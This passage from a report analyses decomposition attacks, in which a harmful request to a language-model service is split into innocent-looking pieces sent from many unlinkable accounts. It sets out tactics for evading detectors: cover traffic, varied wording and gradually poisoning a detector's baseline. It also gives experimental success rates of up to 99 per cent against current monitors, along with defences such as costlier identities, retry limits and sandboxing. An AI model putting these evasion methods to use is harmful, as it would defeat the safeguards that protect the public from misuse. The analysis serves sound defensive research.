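| More varied probes | Resemblance between probes | More failed attempts, or less information from each answer |
| Cover in innocent traffic | Signal, through dilution | Extra requests, unless other people supply the cover |
| Shifting the baseline | A reliable measure of normal traffic | Time and a large share of the traffic |

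### What each change costs

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on the attack. The best attack on Chen and colleagues' image detector needed about 97 accounts. In the August 2026 experiment described below, decomposition attacks that used a new identity for every request needed about 3.5 identities per campaign with no defence, and 5.4 against the detector that forced the most retries. At $10 an account, each campaign would cost $35 to $54.

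Waiting is also more practical in some attacks than in others. If TwinGate's store covers 24 days of requests, an attacker who lets each of five pieces expire before sending the next needs about three months. An attack that takes thousands of queries could not proceed at that pace.

Varied wording makes pieces harder to match, though it helped attackers only a little against TwinGate. Sun and colleagues also argue that each new piece is harder to write than the last, because it must differ from all the earlier ones. If every earlier piece rules out half the possible wordings, the fifth takes about 16 tries. This assumes that the exclusions are independent, and an attack with few pieces ends before the number of tries grows large. Their limit on how many sufficiently different pieces can exist constrains attackers even less. If the range of useful requests has ten dimensions and is three times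 as wide as the required spacing in each, the limit is 59,049 pieces.

Attackers can also add innocent requests as cover. Pramod and colleagues include a harder set of attacks in which every second request is innocent and unrelated, which doubles the number of requests. Hiding from a plain sum of scores takes much more cover, about nine innocent requests per probe in the earlier dilution example. Attackers gained little against TwinGate by hiding a harmful piece inside innocent text within a single request, and the best such attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

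An attacker doesn't need to generate cover traffic when other people's requests already provide it. The shared address in the earlier example sends about 100 mildly suspicious requests a day, so a daily limit of 130 would raise a false alarm on less than 1 per cent of days. If an attacker behind that address added ten probes a day, the total would still exceed the limit on only about 3 per cent of days. CUSUM on the daily counts would detect the increase after about ten days and 100 probes.

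An attacker may instead try to make a detector unusable by causing false alarms. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew which innocent requests would arrive next and planted altered copies of them that TwinGate would block. The false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2 per cent of requests, because the altered copies were too different from the real requests to match them.

### Shifting the baseline

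A detector that learns what is normal from recent traffic also learns from the attacker's traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can exploit this in a simple case. Their detector averages n past inputs and flags a new one if it is more than a distance r from the average. Accepted inputs become part of the average, so an attacker can gradually move the average towards an input that the detector would currently flag.

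Let s be the distance the average has to move, as a multiple of r. If the detector keeps every input, the attacker needs at least n(e^s − 1) inputs, because each new one moves the average less. If it keeps only a fixed number of inputs, about s·n are enough. With n = 1,000 and s = 3, the attacker needs about 19,000 inputs in the first case and 3,000 in the second. But a detector that keeps every input adapts poorly to real changes in traffic.

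These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new traffic. An attacker who supplies only a share ν can't move the average by more than

ν / (1 − ν)

on average, however long the attack lasts. With 5 per cent of the traffic, the limit is 0.053 r, and moving the average by a full r takes half the traffic. The result holds as long as the detector keeps accepting innocent inputs. If it starts rejecting them, the attacker's share of what it learns from grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a detector that returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning when false alarms exceed a cap. With a cap of 1 per cent of innocent inputs, the limit for the same attacker is 0.063 r.

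A small shift may be all an attacker needs. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of attack on a detector trained on 250 real web requests, with the attacker controlling all new traffic. The attacks succeeded after replacing between 0 and 35 per cent of the stored requests. By their formula, an attacker must supply about 9 per cent of the traffic to cause a shift of 0.1 r. Few attackers could supply that much of a large service's traffic, but an account's owner supplies all of that account's traffic. Comparing each customer with their own past reduces false alarms, but it therefore gives a patient attacker full control of the baseline.

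A count is vulnerable to the same tactic. In the earlier example, innocent users send about 100 mildly suspicious requests an hour, and CUSUM detects a sudden increase of five an hour in about two days. If the defender resets the baseline every week, an attacker who raises their rate by half a request an hour each month keeps traffic very close to the baseline, and after a year is sending six requests an hour. Comparing current traffic with last year's would reveal the 6 per cent rise, but growth in innocent traffic could also explain it.

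CUSUM can sometimes detect the poisoning itself. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) used it to screen training data for a model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. On one task, its AUC was 0.864 for aggressive poisoning but 0.509, close to chance, when the attacker prioritised stealth. The researchers note that another sequential detector might still find the stealthy poisoning.

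A second detector can make adaptation harder. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) examines malware classifiers paired with a detector for unfamiliar data. An attacker has to defeat both, and some attacks that worked on the classifier did not work well on the detector. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), most research on poisoning in these systems concerns detectors that keep learning, while contamination of a detector's initial training data has received less attention.

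### When an attack and innocent use look identical

All these changes leave some trace that a better detector might find. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, whose first author also led the work on TwinGate, asks what a defender can do when the traces that would link an attacker's requests are missing altogether. It distinguishes two ways of dividing up the same requests:

- A *linkable group* contains the requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account.
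- An *access coalition* is a party that can bring together the answers to all its requests. It may be one person with many accounts.

Suppose a harmful task needs the answers to three requests, A, B and C, and each arrives from a different account. In one case, a single attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, three strangers each want one answer for an innocent purpose. The text, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, so any detector must treat them alike. Allowing all three requests permits the attack in the first case, while blocking any of them denies an innocent person an answer in the second.

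More analysis of the requests would not help, because embeddings, summaries, suspicion scores and the model's draft answers all come from the same requests and would also be identical. The example shows that a detector can't tell an attack from innocent use when the two look the same. It does not show that real attacks always look like innocent use.

### The limit with one attempt

The study then calculates how much protection a defender can get for a given number of wrongful blocks. A matched innocent request asks for the same piece as one of the attacker's requests, but comes from someone who won't combine the answer with the other pieces. If the attacker has one attempt at each piece,

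attack success ≥ 1 − B/D

Attack success here is the attacker's chance of obtaining every piece of the least protected task. B is the average number of matched innocent requests that the defender blocks during a campaign. Each task has a piece with the fewest matched innocent requests, and D is the sum of those smallest counts over all tasks.

For example, suppose the defender protects a task that has three pieces, which 40, 25 and 10 innocent people respectively also request. D is then 10. If the defender is willing to block one innocent request on average, the attack still succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

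To stop the task, the defender has to block the attacker's request for at least one piece. Since that request looks like all the others for the same piece, a 10 per cent chance of blocking it means blocking 10 per cent of the others too. Blocking the piece that the fewest innocent people want harms the fewest of them. A defender can reach the limit by choosing that piece for every task and, with probability B/D, blocking all requests for the chosen pieces throughout the campaign.

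The proof assumes that the defender has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what every request provides. It also assumes that the attacker has no other way to complete a task and that no request counts towards two pieces. The crucial assumption is that, given everything the defender can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece.

That assumption can fail when account histories differ. If innocent people request the pieces from established accounts while the attacker always uses new ones, the defender can block new accounts. In the study's data, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8 per cent of matched innocent requests. When innocent users also came from new accounts, stopping every one-attempt attack meant blocking 17.5 per cent of matched innocent requests.

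### Retries and feedback

If both attackers and innocent users may try up to R times for each piece, the limit becomes

attack success ≥ 1 − b / (d(R − (R − 1)b))

where b is the share of matched innocent requests that the defender blocks, counting retries as separate requests. The number d is the counterpart of D as a share. For each task, take the piece that the fewest innocent users want, find the share of all matched innocent users who want it, and add these shares over the tasks. The formula also assumes a steady stream of requests in which innocent users retry just as attackers do, and in which the attacker remains indistinguishable from them at every attempt.

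With d at 0.0506 and b at 1 per cent, the formula gives these lower limits:

| Attempts allowed | Lowest possible attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% |
| 5 | 96.0% |
| 16 | 98.8% |

Attack success rises because the defence must now block every attempt at a piece to withhold it. With sixteen attempts, each innocent user who never gets an answer adds sixteen blocked requests to the count. Blocking 1 per cent of requests therefore shuts out 1 per cent of innocent users when R, the number of attempts, is 1, but only 0.063 per cent when R is 16.

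If the defender counts users instead of requests, the limit is 1 − f/d, where f is the share of innocent users who never get an answer. This limit does not depend on R, so with f at 1 per cent it stays at about 80 per cent however often people retry. For an ideal defender, the rise from 80 to 99 per cent therefore comes entirely from counting every blocked attempt.

Real detectors may also block one version of a request and allow another. Suppose an attack needs four pieces and a detector blocks each attempt with a probability of 50 per cent. The attack succeeds 6 per cent of the time with one attempt per piece, but 88 per cent with five. This assumes that earlier failures don't affect later attempts. TwinGate stores failed attempts, which may be why Sun and colleagues found that allowing more attempts hardly helped the attacker.

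Attackers can also learn from each decision. In the August study, an attacker who always took the same approach succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time. One who used a standard learning algorithm, and saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request, reached 99.4 per cent. The defender cannot learn in the same way, because blocking a request does not reveal whether the person behind it was an attacker.

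### The experiment

The researchers started with 491 artificial cybersecurity programming tasks and ran all the code in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Two commercial models refused every task when asked directly. The researchers kept the 262 tasks that the attacker's own model could not complete alone, where the protected service answered each piece separately and the combined code passed all the tests. In 91 of these tasks, every piece had at least ten matched innocent requests. Those 91 tasks had 365 pieces and 11,393 innocent requests in total. A language model wrote most of the innocent requests, and each request had to produce code that passed the same test as the attacker's piece.

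Which request belonged to the attacker also changed from run to run while the text stayed the same, so no detector could succeed by recognising particular wording. The researchers chose each detector's threshold using separate tasks. They accepted a result only if the detector blocked at most 1 per cent of matched innocent requests and at most 0.5 per cent of ordinary, unrelated ones.

The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks and allowed one attempt per piece:

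| Detector | Attack success | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Language model reading a running summary and related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted version of TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of the pieces, pooled over all users | 0% | 22.3% |
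| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The summary-based detector was the best practical one within both caps. It blocked 0.65 per cent of the attacker's requests and 0.64 per cent of the matched innocent ones, so it could barely tell them apart. On 11 further, unseen families of tasks, attacks succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time against every detector within the caps. With one retry, they always succeeded when matched innocent requests were plentiful.

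The researchers also ran a version in which the detectors could learn to recognise the original attack requests. Two simple detectors then cut attack success to averages of 9 and 0 per cent. One retry with different wording brought it back to about 99 per cent against both.

### Why two detectors that worked elsewhere blocked nothing

These results don't contradict the earlier tests of TwinGate and the clustering monitor, because most of the innocent users in those tests wanted something unrelated to the attack. In the August experiment, the adapted clustering monitor separated task pieces from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.97, and a repaired version of TwinGate scored 0.78. Neither could separate the attacker's requests from matched innocent ones once the researchers removed an introduction that appeared only in the innocent requests.

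The false-positive rates also have different denominators. TwinGate's 0.2 per cent is a share of all innocent requests. In one August test, matched requests made up 0.061 per cent of innocent traffic, so a detector could have blocked them all and stayed below 0.2 per cent. With exact knowledge of the pieces, it could have stopped every attack by blocking about 0.016 per cent of all innocent requests, but this would have turned away a quarter of the people who had an innocent reason to ask for a piece.

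The attacks differed too. Brown and colleagues say clustering helps when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence, as they did when several agents worked on the same target. The August experiment removed as much of that evidence as possible.

The adapted detectors were also weaker than the originals. The clustering monitor used a small language model with 2 billion parameters, which read at most the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched innocent requests began with more than 400 characters of background, so the model never reached the question in those requests. TwinGate read about 4 per cent of a typical request. Giving it more text improved its scores, but almost every request still had a near-perfect match in the store, so no threshold within the caps would block anything.

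In both cases, the calibration set a threshold that no request could reach, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the original detectors would perform on these tasks. The mathematical limit would still apply to them if its assumptions held.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The tasks were artificial programming exercises, and splitting them was difficult even without a detector. Only 262 of the 491 tasks (53 per cent) worked from start to finish. The success rates in the table cover only tasks that passed this stage, so an attacker starting with an arbitrary task would do much worse.

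The matched innocent requests matter more. Language models wrote them to order, and the researchers chose the 91 tasks because such requests were plentiful. Nobody knows how often real users ask for the pieces of a harmful task. With only one matched innocent request for each of the attacker's, the summary-based detector cut attack success on the unseen families to 39.8 per cent within both caps, although success rose to 84.2 per cent with five attempts. If no innocent person wants a particular piece, the defender can block it without refusing any innocent user. The limit on pooling is therefore strictest for tasks made of common pieces, such as ordinary programming functions, and may hardly matter for tasks that need something unusual.

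The experiment also gave attackers a free new identity for every request and retry. Real operators often leave evidence that links their accounts, but even a perfect link between two accounts helps the defender only if the attacker uses both for the same task.

### What escapes the limit

Reliable linkage can solve this problem where better analysis of the requests can't. In the experiment, a detector that knew the pieces exactly but kept a separate record for each identity stopped no attacks, because every request came from a new identity. A detector that also knew who combined the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

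Expensive identities deter attackers without identifying them. If a detector may block only 1 per cent of matched requests, an attacker it cannot distinguish from legitimate users needs about 1 per cent more attempts, which adds almost nothing to the attack's cost. The added cost therefore has to come from the identities themselves. If an attack needs four identities, raising the price of each from $10 to $1,000 raises the total from $40 to $4,000.

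A limit on retries has to apply across identities, or the attacker will retry from another account. *STAR* (2026) describes a system that enforces a limit without revealing which requests come from the same user. An attacker with N registered users, each allowed K requests per period, can make at most K × N requests in that period. If K is 5, an attacker who needs 50 attempts must register ten users or spread the attempts over more periods. But hiding which requests come from the same user also removes the account histories that many pooling detectors rely on. A limit on retries would also not be enough by itself, since attacks in the example above still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with a single attempt.

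The defender can also restrict what people do with the answers. A service that runs code for its users can sandbox that code, limit its access to outside systems, or require proof that a customer has permission to test a target. If an attacker has to combine the pieces on the service's own machines, the defender can examine the combined result instead of guessing who holds which piece. This does not work for answers that an attacker can copy and assemble elsewhere.
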